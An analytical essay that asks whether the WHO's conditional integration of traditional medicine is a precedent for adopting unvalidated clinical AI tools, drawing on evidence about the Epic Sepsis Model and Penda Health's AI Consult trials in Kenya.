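# The WHO's policy on traditional medicine as a model for introducing unproven AI tools into clinical care

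## Traditional medicine, clinical AI and what counts as validation

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, encourages its member states to bring traditional medicine into their health systems. Clinical trials have tested only some of the remedies and practices involved, and the WHO also calls for research and regulation and warns about risks. Hospitals face a comparable decision about artificial intelligence (AI) programs that read scans, predict illness or draft medical notes. Many of these programs come into use before anyone has published evidence that they improve patients' health. The WHO's policy looks like a precedent for accepting unproven software under conditions similar to those for unproven remedies. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as validation, a word that people apply to anything from a good score on old records to proof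 that fewer patients die.

### Traditional medicine and integration

The WHO's *Traditional medicine* page defines traditional medicine as systems of health care, codified or not, that pre-date biomedicine and are distinct from it. Examples include Indian ayurveda and traditional Chinese medicine, which uses herbal prescriptions and acupuncture. The WHO uses "complementary medicine" for practices from outside a country's mainstream, so acupuncture is traditional in China and complementary in much of Europe. Integrative medicine combines traditional or complementary medicine with biomedicine. The WHO now groups all three in one strategy, and "traditional medicine" can serve as shorthand for them.

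Integration means bringing a practice into a health system's services, training, regulation or insurance, and a country can do some of these without the others. The WHO's *Global review*, the opening chapter of its strategy for 2002–2005, called countries "integrative" only if they registered the products and practitioners, offered the treatments in hospitals, covered them through insurance, taught them and funded research. Only China, North Korea, South Korea and Vietnam qualified. At that time, India regulated herbal products, taught traditional medicine at universities and offered it in some hospitals, but health insurance did not cover it. Integration is conditional when it depends on stated requirements, such as a limit on risk, evidence that someone must gather, or a date for review.

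Confusing the WHO's role with those of regulators and insurers makes its policy sound stronger than it is. The WHO advises. Its *Draft global traditional medicine strategy (2025–2034)* (2024) lists setting standards for products and training requirements for practitioners among the actions for member states, while WHO staff are to write guidelines and encourage research. Member states agreed the final strategy on 26 May 2025 (WHO, 2025), but their vote did not license any herb or clinic. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a product and for what purpose, and public or private insurers then decide whether to pay for it. China, India and South Korea now cover traditional medicine in their public insurance to varying degrees, according to *Policy implications of WHO's Global traditional medicine strategy 2025–2034*, an article by WHO staff (Wong, Ahn and colleagues, 2025).

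The same article suggests that policy on traditional medicine has advanced faster than the evidence. Of the 106 member states that answered a WHO survey, 90 reported a national policy in 2023, up from 25 in 1999, yet 101 named a lack of research data as a main barrier to developing the field. These answers do not show what share of practices lack trials, but they come from the governments that would have to supply the evidence.

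### Clinical AI tools

Clinical AI tools fall roughly into three kinds. Image readers look for disease in scans, slides or photographs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial in which software sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

Risk predictors combine vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses from the patient's record into a score for a problem that has not yet happened or been noticed. A much-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American company Epic Systems builds into its electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score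 passes a threshold. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2, while more than 100 were still using version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

The third kind is the assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. It can summarise a record, draft a letter or answer a doctor's question about a drug. A hospital can check a sepsis score against whether the patient developed sepsis, but an assistant's output is open-ended, so no single figure measures its accuracy across everything users might ask.

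### Levels of validation

Validation here means evidence, gathered in the setting where a practice or tool is meant to be used, that it is safe and does what its makers or practitioners claim. Much of what vendors call validation doesn't meet this standard. Radiologists have a six-level scale, adapted from 1991 work by Fryback and Thornbury, that runs from technical feasibility to costs for society. Four levels are enough for most purposes, and there is evidence about the Epic Sepsis Model at each.

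The lowest level of validation is accuracy on stored data. A developer runs the tool on past records with known outcomes and measures how well its scores separate patients who had the condition from those who didn't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1.

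To check accuracy at a new hospital, University of Michigan researchers tested version 1 of Epic's model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. It scored 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert on almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after treatment had begun. A model can score well by predicting sepsis that doctors have already spotted, without helping any patients. Michigan's score fell within the range found at other hospitals, which ran from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

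Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, performs better than version 1. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. Even so, only 13% to 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, because most patients don't have it. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of cases flags 25 of those visits, but it also flags 17% of the other 959, or 163, so only 25 of 188 alerts are correct. The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that borrowed another's alert setting could get very different results.

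The answer also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of version 2 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, in which the model scored live patients but clinicians did not see the scores. Across 198,494 visits, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions was used. Silent testing also prevents the tool from influencing the diagnoses used to judge it. In the four-system study, clinicians were already seeing version 2's alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the model look more accurate than it was.

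The third level, effect on clinicians' decisions, requires comparing care with the tool to care without it. The evidence above does not establish that anyone acts differently. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to either standard care or care with a sepsis warning shown to doctors and sent to pharmacists. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. The trial tested Epic's software in 2019, when version 1 was the only version on release.

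The fourth level is effect on patients. The same trial found a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the four weeks after arrival, against 22.5 days under standard care. This is a real gain, but it comes from one emergency department, and the trial tested the alerts together with follow-up by pharmacists. The evidence that later use of the model reduced deaths is weaker. A preprint from a single health system, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died after clinicians began to see the scores, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a statistical model of earlier patients. The patients were not randomised, so any other change in the hospitals in late 2024 could explain part of the gap.

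A tool that does poorly at one of the four levels may still do well at a higher one. Version 1 had poor accuracy at Michigan but still appears to have helped patients in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the Cleveland trial, explained in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that the Michigan study measured how the model performs, while his measured whether a physician performs better with it. A mediocre alarm may be useful where staff have time to investigate it, but even a good alarm is useless if everyone has learned to dismiss it.

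A tool without evidence at some level may be untested, or it may have been tested and failed. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products that held the European certificate required for sale. As of March 2023, 34% of the products had no paper at all. Another 35% had papers only on technical performance or diagnostic accuracy, and 31% had at least one on a higher level, such as radiologists' judgements, treatment or costs. The European regulation requires makers to provide clinical evidence, but the public cannot see it. A product may therefore seem untested only because a hospital has no way of finding out whether it was tested. The share without a paper also fell over time, from 61% in 2020 to 19% in 2023 among the 85 products that the researchers could trace.

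Saying that something has been tested and found not to work is a much stronger claim, because it requires a study large and careful enough to have detected a worthwhile benefit. Michigan's result comes close to disproving one narrow claim, that version 1 would rank patients there as well as Epic's information sheet indicated. Whether sepsis alerts save lives remains an open question because the studies are weak. A review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) concluded that existing studies do not support a reduction in adult deaths or length of stay, but it rated the evidence from wards and whole hospitals as low in strength.

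Even a large trial with good results cannot rule out every harm. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled 105,934 women and counted interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial as a non-inferiority test, to show that AI support was not worse by more than 20%. The plausible range for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18, which meets that aim but is also consistent with a small increase in missed cancers.

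Untested remedies also differ in whether they work. Artemisinin, a leading malaria drug, came from traditional Chinese knowledge of a plant that had been used for centuries without a modern trial. Before researchers studied the plant, no formal evidence distinguished it from herbs that have no effect. A policy for untested practices has to cover both kinds, but it need not be as open to practices that have already failed a fair test.

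### Locked and self-updating tools

A herbal preparation may vary from batch to batch, but software can change completely overnight. A locked tool stays the same until its maker releases a new version, while a self-updating tool changes during use without anyone deciding on each change. A predictor that adjusted its own weights after every discharge would be self-updating. Some people also use the term for tools that their makers replace often, and many tools called self-updating are of this kind. Engineers train a new version and somebody decides to release it, but the hospital may notice little more than different output under the same product name. The distinction matters because a decision to release gives a regulator or a hospital a point at which to ask for evidence.

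The Epic model doesn't fit neatly into one category. Version 1 is a formula with fixed coefficients. Version 2 learns from each hospital's own past records before it goes live, so the model differs between hospitals, but it does not go on learning by itself. Dutta and colleagues report that the version, training settings and calibration at their hospitals stayed unchanged throughout the study, which makes it a locked tool with many local copies. A locked tool can still lose accuracy as patients, practice or data change, a problem known as drift. The same researchers checked for drift every week and found none over a period of less than six months.

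### The argument from precedent

Staged adoption means introducing a tool in steps, each with more patients or less supervision, and requiring evidence before the next step. The case for treating the WHO's policy as a precedent for it rests on four premises:

1. The WHO accepts unproven practices into health systems on conditions.
2. Those conditions limit harm and produce evidence.
3. AI tools are like traditional remedies in the respects that matter.
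4. The likeness holds as the tools change.

If all four premises are true, health systems have good reason to adopt AI tools that lack validation, provided they do so in stages and on conditions like the WHO's. The first premise concerns what the policy asks for, which can be checked against the WHO's documents. The second concerns what has happened in countries that follow such a policy, which may differ because a country can require research by law and never fund it. The third applies the lesson from remedies to software, and requires the two to be alike only in whatever makes the conditions work, such as how quickly harm shows itself and whether anyone is placed to notice. Someone could accept these three premises for a tool as it stands today and still reject the fourth. The precedent would then cover only the version that a hospital examined, and the next release would need its own justification.

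## What the WHO asks of countries on traditional medicine

Since 2002, the WHO's written strategies have called for integrating traditional practices that are safe and effective, which means that evidence should come first. This contradicts the first premise of the argument from precedent, that the WHO accepts unproven practices into health systems under certain conditions. But the WHO can't enforce its policy, so countries can still integrate practices before there is evidence for them.

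### From Alma-Ata to the 2025 strategy

Ashworth and Cloatre, in *Enacting a depoliticised alterity*, date the WHO's interest in traditional medicine to the late 1960s, a period of decolonisation and pan-African politics. In 1978 the Declaration of Alma-Ata, adopted at an international conference, formally recognised traditional medicine's role in primary health care, the basic services that people turn to first. The WHO did not have a global strategy on traditional medicine until more than twenty years later.

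In *Disciplinary incorporation*, Polat (2026) traces the policy from the WHO's 2000 research guidelines, which defined traditional medicine as knowledge and practices used in health care "whether explicable or not". The strategy for 2002–2005 then called for more research and regulation, and for integration where practices were safe, effective and affordable. It also aimed to raise the share of member states with a national policy from 13% to 25%, and the share reached 31%. This was a success, but a government could help meet the target by adopting a policy without running any trials.

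The next strategy, for 2014–2023, focused on regulation and practitioners. The WHO published benchmarks for training in ayurveda, chiropractic and other systems, with minimum education requirements and safety guidelines. In declarations of 2019 and 2023, the United Nations General Assembly supported including traditional and complementary medicine in health systems if it was safe and evidence-based.

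Polat calls the WHO both a promoter and a gatekeeper, because it has widened official recognition but reserves it for practices that can meet biomedical and bureaucratic standards. Ashworth and Cloatre find that the WHO's acceptance increasingly depends on standardisation and regulation. The policy has therefore become more conditional over the decades, at least in its wording.

### Four objectives and who carries them out

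The strategy for 2025–2034 has four objectives: evidence, regulation, integration, and cooperation with sectors outside health. The draft that the WHO put before its Executive Board in December 2024 lists actions under each objective for member states, WHO staff, and "partners and stakeholders", which include universities, professional bodies and companies.

Under the first objective, governments are to draw up a national research agenda, set aside money for it, run studies and collect data from routine care. WHO staff are to write guidance on research methods and encourage countries to enter their trials in a WHO registry. Governments and research institutions are therefore responsible for almost all the work of finding out whether a remedy works.

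The second objective covers regulation, which the WHO wants to be "risk-based", with requirements that vary by product or service. Governments are to set standards, and companies and practitioners should take part in systems for monitoring harm. WHO staff work on an international herbal pharmacopoeia, a reference work of quality standards for herbal medicines.

Third, on integration, the WHO asks governments to "determine if and how" safe and effective practices can support their health systems, so a country may decide against it. For countries that go ahead, the WHO's suggestions include providing stable funding, incorporating traditional approaches into clinical guidelines, adding safe and effective treatments to the national list of essential medicines, and setting up ways to monitor safety and evaluate outcomes. WHO staff are to supply indicators for this monitoring, and the WHO has published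 a 71-page reference list of them.

The fourth objective extends beyond health care to biodiversity, culture and intellectual property. Its main point for medicine is that communities should share in the benefits of products that come from their knowledge.

The draft does not require a country to complete one objective before starting the next, although their order suggests a sequence of gathering evidence, regulating the practices that pass and then integrating them. It sets no deadline for a country's research and has no provision for suspending integration if the research never happens. Progress reports on the strategy as a whole are due in 2030 and 2034 to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of member states that governs the WHO. Individual practices have no review dates, and the WHO leaves each country to set them.

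The WHO also cannot compel a country to do the research, and the strategy sets no penalty for a government that integrates a remedy and never studies it. The draft describes support for national plans "in accordance with their national capacities, priorities, relevant legislation, culture and circumstances", and it encourages governments to report on their progress.

### How much evidence the text requires

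The titles of the regulation and integration objectives both include the phrase "safe and effective", and the December draft also states that people who choose traditional medicine should have access to products with "proven safety and efficacy". Read literally, this wording excludes untested practices from what the WHO wants countries to integrate into health care. Those practices belong under the first objective, as subjects for research.

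A looser guiding principle in the strategy bases decisions on the "best available evidence" from research and practice, taking cost, fairness and acceptability into account where appropriate. For many remedies, the best available evidence is poor. The draft does not define how much evidence is needed to call a practice effective, so two governments could reach opposite decisions about the same herb and both claim to be following the WHO.

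The wording changed between December 2024 and the Assembly's vote in May 2025. Three posts on a blog about traditional medicine contain long extracts from the later text: *WHO Global Traditional Medicine Strategy 2025–2034* (2025), its continuation *WHO Global Traditional Medicine Strategy 2025–2034 (B)* (2025) and the earlier *WHO Traditional Medicine Global Strategy 2025-2034* (2025). These are unofficial copies, but on the most disputed sentence, Wong and colleagues, who work for the WHO, describe the adopted strategy in almost the same words.

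| Subject | December 2024 draft | May 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of products and services for medical use | "The same stringent regulatory standards" | "The highest standard of science and stringent regulatory provisions, as appropriate to national requirements" |
| When services count as integrated | When biomedicine and traditional medicine are aligned | When both "are proven safe and effective" and are aligned or complementary |
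| Aim of integration | To reorient health services "towards a more holistic approach" | To reorient health services |
| Claims without evidence | No statement | The WHO "consistently refutes" them |

The first change matters most for the argument from precedent. "The same" standards presumably meant those that apply to other medicines, though the draft did not say so. The adopted wording lets a country's existing law determine the standard, because it qualifies "highest" with a reference to national requirements, even though "highest" sounds stricter. Some regulators accept long-standing use in place of clinical trials for certain herbal products. Under the December wording, such a regulator would have been treating herbal products more leniently than the WHO recommended, but under the adopted wording it can say it is applying its national requirements.

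The other three changes put more emphasis on evidence. The addition of "proven" is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the WHO approves of integrating untested practices. Overall, the revised text is firmer about what integration should involve but weaker about what regulators should demand.

### What countries have done

Of the 106 countries in the WHO's 2023 survey, 90 had a national policy on traditional medicine and 101 reported a lack of research data. Since only 16 had no policy, at least 85 countries had a policy and also reported the lack of data.

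The share of countries with a policy on traditional medicine has risen since 1999, but the rise may have been less steep than the survey suggests. Only 106 of the WHO's 194 member states answered. If none of the other 88 had a policy, the share would be 46%, still well above the 13% baseline in the 2002 strategy. Polat cites a 2019 WHO report that counted 98 countries with policies, more than the 90 counted in 2023. The apparent fall probably reflects which governments answered, since there is no sign that countries have been abandoning their policies.

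A policy can restrict a practice as well as promote it, so having one also does not mean that a country has admitted untested treatments. The 2019 report gives a better idea of what governments had done, counting 124 countries that regulated herbal medicines, 78 that regulated practitioners, 75 with a national research institute for the field and 45 where health insurance covered some of these treatments. Far more countries regulated herbal medicines than covered any of these treatments through insurance, and many that regulated herbal medicines had no national institute to study them.

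Delegates from Comoros and Togo told the 2025 Assembly that people in their countries use traditional medicine widely, although the sector is unregulated (Shetty, 2025, *WHO's Big Push to Integrate Traditional Medicine into Global Healthcare Framework*). Governments in that position are deciding how to supervise treatments that patients already use.

Lack of money is the most obvious reason to doubt that research will catch up. Shetty found no funding figures in the strategy, and neither the WHO nor any country pledged new money for research when the Assembly approved it. The WHO then had a budget deficit of $1.5 billion and had already cut its budget by nearly a quarter. Traditional medicine includes thousands of remedies, and the largest sum Shetty mentions came earlier, in 2022, when India gave the WHO $85 million over ten years for evidence-building and a global centre for traditional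 medicine in the Indian city of Jamnagar.

There were no pledges in May, but at a WHO summit in New Delhi that December, 75 member states and other groups made specific, time-bound commitments to carry out the strategy, according to the WHO (2025), which will present progress on them at the next summit in 2027. These commitments need not include money for trials, but outsiders can check whether they are met.

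### Objections from three directions

In February 2025, the European Union (EU) told the WHO's Executive Board that it was not ready to adopt the draft. In its statement, *WHO 156th Executive Board* (2025), the EU said that any norms for research, regulation or integration should follow the same principles of safety, effectiveness and rigour as biomedical approaches. It also distinguished between safeguarding traditional knowledge and integrating it into medical systems. A country can record a healing ritual, protect it from commercial exploitation and honour its practitioners without offering it in a hospital. The EU feared that a "vague umbrella term" would blur this distinction and lend the WHO's scientific reputation to treatments that do nothing or cause harm.

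At the Assembly in May, Poland's delegate, speaking for the EU, urged the WHO to be "firm and vocal" against harmful or ineffective practices presented as alternative medicine, and to guard against conflicts of interest when it works with industry on standards. The WHO replied that the strategy did not favour traditional medicine over biomedicine, and that the strategy's aim was to use the potential of traditional medicine "based on evidence".

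In *WHO adopts new global strategy on traditional medicine* (Davison, 2025), Rudi Eggers, the WHO's director of integrated health services, said that some member states wanted traditional medicine regulated in exactly the same way as any other medicine, while others felt "almost exactly opposite". This makes the phrase about national requirements look like a compromise, although the EU had also asked for flexibility. Its February statement called for common scientific principles, but also asked that states implement the strategy according to their own cultural factors and legal frameworks. A government can't meet both requests where its own law conflicts with the common principles.

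In its statement to the Assembly, the People's Health Movement (PHM, 2025), a network of health activists, argued that the strategy privileged "Western scientific paradigms" over Indigenous ways of knowing. It also argued that insisting on "evidence-based" validation could displace practices rooted in land, culture and spirituality. PHM wanted communities to lead research, and it wanted agreements on biodiversity and Indigenous rights to take priority over trade rules when the two conflict.

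Part of this objection concerns ownership, which the WHO had partly addressed. The December draft cites the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, although it does not rank either above trade law. The objection about proof is harder to settle. A healing ceremony may matter to people for reasons that no trial of symptoms would capture, and a health ministry could support it on those grounds. But if a healer claims that a plant lowers blood pressure, researchers can test that claim without judging the tradition behind it.

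The WHO has been consistent on this point. At its first summit on traditional medicine, in 2023, it stated that "centuries of use are not a guarantee of efficacy", according to AFP's *WHO holds first traditional medicine summit* (2023). It has been more flexible about methods. Wong and colleagues note that individualised treatments are often difficult to study with conventional trials, and that the strategy promotes adaptive designs, in which researchers can change features of a trial as results come in, following rules fixed in advance. An adaptive trial can still show that a treatment has failed, so using one need not lower the standard of evidence.

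Some physicians object to integration itself. Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale University, argues on Science-Based Medicine, the website he founded, that doctors can already adopt any treatment with good evidence, wherever it comes from, so a special integration programme mainly helps treatments without such evidence. He also suspects that the WHO's interest in "real-world data" and "complexity science" will produce weak observational studies, in which treatments appear to help patients who would have recovered anyway.

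The argument about openness is right in principle, but it depends on somebody having done the research. A company has little reason to pay for a trial of a plant that anyone can grow, and Novella accepts that public support for research into unprofitable treatments is reasonable. That is a reason to fund trials, but not to put the remedy into routine care before the results are known.

Novella's other main objection is that the strategy lets evidence strengthen the case for a treatment but has no step for removing one that fails. He goes too far in claiming that the WHO never considers whether treatments work, since the December draft asks countries to evaluate outcomes and WHO staff to develop indicators for assessing safety and effectiveness. But none of the draft's 45 or so actions for member states is to withdraw a practice that has failed. The research actions have the same slant, since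 countries are to conduct studies "to support the evidence base". The adopted text's sentence about refuting unsupported claims commits the WHO to speaking out, not to asking health ministries to stop paying for the treatments. In a separate post on Science-Based Medicine, Novella concedes that the WHO has taken a hard line on homeopathy in the past, though under pressure from scientists.

PHM and Novella both doubt that the WHO can promote traditional medicine and evaluate it at the same time, though they disagree about almost everything else. PHM expects evaluation to destroy what is distinctive in the traditions, while Novella expects promotion to take priority over evaluation. The text alone doesn't settle who is right, because that depends on what governments do when a popular remedy fails a trial.

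### The advisory group and the WHO's position in 2026

In December 2025 the WHO set up an expert body, the Strategic and Technical Advisory Group on Traditional, Complementary and Integrative Medicine, to advise it on these questions. The WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, gave as the reason that the field's rapid growth "has not always been matched by strong evidence standards", regulation or sustainable governance (WHO, 2025).

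The group has 19 independent experts, who serve two-year terms. One co-chair, Susan Wieland, directs the complementary medicine section of Cochrane, known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence. The other, Martins Emeje, heads Nigeria's agency for developing natural medicines. The group first met in New Delhi on 17 December, where its urgent priorities included new research methods, generating evidence, digital technology, training and preserving traditional knowledge. A workplan for 2026–2027 was to follow. The group can recommend research priorities and standards to the WHO, but it cannot order a trial or take a product off sale.

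WHO officials continued to prioritize evidence in 2026. Saia Ma'u Piukala, the regional director for the Western Pacific, said in October that even long-used practices require rigorous validation of their efficacy and safety, according to Xinhua's *China plays important role in advancing traditional medicine globally, WHO official says* (2026). In the same interview, Piukala praised China's experience of integrating traditional medicine into primary care as particularly relevant to other countries in the region. That praise is consistent with the call for validation only if China validated the practices before integrating them.

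### Two precedents

There are therefore two conflicting precedents for AI tools. The written rule requires evidence of safety and effectiveness before a practice becomes part of ordinary care, and monitoring afterwards. A hospital that applied this rule to an unvalidated sepsis predictor would test it in a study. It could not cite the WHO's strategy to justify turning on the alerts for every patient and looking for evidence later.

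National practice is more permissive than the WHO's rule. Governments have built policies, offices and regulations for traditional medicine even though they report a lack of research data on it, and some register products based on long-standing use. A hospital that adopts an unvalidated tool and promises to study it is doing something similar. It can cite those governments as a precedent, but not the WHO's rule, and the strength of that precedent depends on the results those governments have had. The first premise therefore holds as a claim about countries, and the rest of the argument depends on what their conditions have achieved.

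## Whether the WHO's reasons apply to AI tools

A hospital can follow the example of governments that admit traditional medicine before the trials are done only if their reasons also hold for software. Four reasons come up repeatedly in the WHO's documents and in writing on integration: people already use traditional medicine, it reaches patients who have little other care, communities have rights over their own practices, and a few remedies have led to important drugs.

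### Existing use

People use traditional medicine in 170 of the WHO's 194 member states, according to WHO and ITU's *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025). A ministry that refuses to register herbalists will not stop patients from visiting them, and it loses the chance to inspect what they sell. Abdul‐Samed, Balabanova and colleagues warn in *Bridging Worlds* (2026) that overly burdensome regulation can drive practice underground.

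Chatbots look similar, since anyone with a phone can ask one about a rash and no hospital can prevent it. As early as May 2023, the WHO (2023) described the "meteoric public diffusion" of large language models and their growing experimental use for health. Clinicians have also chosen to use them. In February 2024 Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, added an assistant to its electronic records that commented on a case only when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

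Existing use is a good reason to supervise something but a weaker reason to supply it. A doctor whose patient takes a herbal remedy should check whether it interacts with the patient's other drugs, and can do so without prescribing the herb. Similarly, a hospital can ask patients what a chatbot told them, and warn staff about the questions it answers badly, without buying one. Defenders of adoption can reply that an approved assistant would replace something worse, because the hospital could protect patients' data, keep a record of the answers and correct recurring mistakes. That is a real advantage if the approved tool is safer than the one people use now and they actually switch to it, and a hospital can check both.

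The argument does not apply to most other clinical AI, because patients were not already using it on their own. They did not run sepsis predictors at home before Epic built one into hospital records, and they do not screen their own mammograms. These tools come into use when a hospital decides to adopt them. A vendor can also create use by offering a free trial, and then point to how many doctors have come to rely on the product.

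### Access and the Penda clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Abdul‐Samed and colleagues describe traditional medicine as often the first and most accessible recourse for illness in the region. Research on integrating traditional medicine into health systems supports the point about access better than any claim about recovery. *Integration of traditional and complementary medicine into primary health care systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 studies from low- and middle-income countries, 40 of which touched on service delivery. But 30 of the studies were qualitative, and most of the 43 drew on health providers. Interviews can show that people value having a healer nearby, but they can't establish that the healer's patients got better.

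There is stronger evidence about an AI tool used in the same kind of setting. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In January 2025 the company introduced a new version of its assistant, AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Officers still make every decision. AI Consult reads their notes as they fill in each part of the record and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing.

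Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to the 49 who did not. For the second group, the tool ran in the background but did not show clinicians its output. 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 of these visits.

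In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These are relative reductions, and the published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. So AI Consult prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit in 14, but the panel still found one in almost half of the visits where clinicians had the tool.

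However, the panel rated visits from the clinicians' notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write longer notes, so a visit with identical care but a fuller note could be rated higher. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

Penda's managers deserve some of the credit. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might get much less from it.

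The effect on patients was unclear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Staff filed 12 safety reports, none of which described harm caused by AI Consult's advice. Two patients died, one in each group, and in both cases the tool had raised relevant red alerts. One clinician could not see the alerts, and the other may not have seen them. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

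A later randomised trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report randomising 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolling 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

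The trial confirmed that the tool improves the diagnoses and treatment plans clinicians record, which expert reviewers were more likely to find appropriate in the AI group. The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, and that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. There is therefore good evidence that AI Consult improves clinicians' decisions, but it has not been shown to improve patients' health.

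Two weeks may be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. One case cannot show that the tool improves health on average, but a child with a heart defect might well count as a treatment success after 14 days even if nobody had noticed the defect.

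### Whether "better than nothing" is the right comparison

Every patient in both studies at Penda saw a clinical officer, so the common argument that an unproven tool in a poor country is better than nothing doesn't apply there. Penda also had an older, rule-based system of reminders for common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, it had raised adherence to guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. The trial supports giving AI Consult to clinical officers as a second check, at a cost of about four US cents per patient for the model, but it doesn't support replacing the officers.

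Whether a tool does good depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose an assistant correctly sends nine in ten seriously ill people to a nurse and wrongly reassures the tenth, and everyone follows its advice. In a district where only 60 of every 100 such people would otherwise have seen a nurse, the assistant raises the number to 90, a large gain. In a town where 95 would have seen one, equally accurate advice lowers the number to 90, so five more people miss out on care.

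The WHO has doubts about the access argument. When it issued guidance on generative AI in January 2024, it warned that the technology could be "dangerous" for people in lower-income countries (Adam, 2024, *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns*). In one of the WHO's examples, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease and gets an approach suited only to a rich country. Another concern, reported by the vaccine alliance Gavi, is that health systems may come to depend on models that nobody maintains.

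Penda ran into the first of these problems and largely solved it. Early on, AI Consult recommended tests that the clinics did not have, and at the end some clinicians still wanted it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely. Penda's staff wrote local guidelines into the model's instructions and revised them as complaints came in. They could do this because Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had its own quality and technology teams. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards of care might benefit more because they have more errors to prevent. That is plausible, but such clinics are less likely to have anyone who can correct the tool. Access is still the best of the four reasons for adopting AI, as long as someone has compared the tool with the care that patients would otherwise get.

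### Rights

A community has a claim to its healing practices whether or not they work. Abdul‐Samed and colleagues base this claim on the collective authority of Indigenous peoples, many of whom were colonised and dispossessed, over their knowledge and biological resources. They want communities to lead decisions about research and the sharing of benefits, because consultation leaves the authority with someone else. In 2024 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another United Nations agency, adopted a treaty that gives part of this claim a legal form by requiring patent applicants to disclose the origin of any genetic resources or associated traditional knowledge on which their invention is based.

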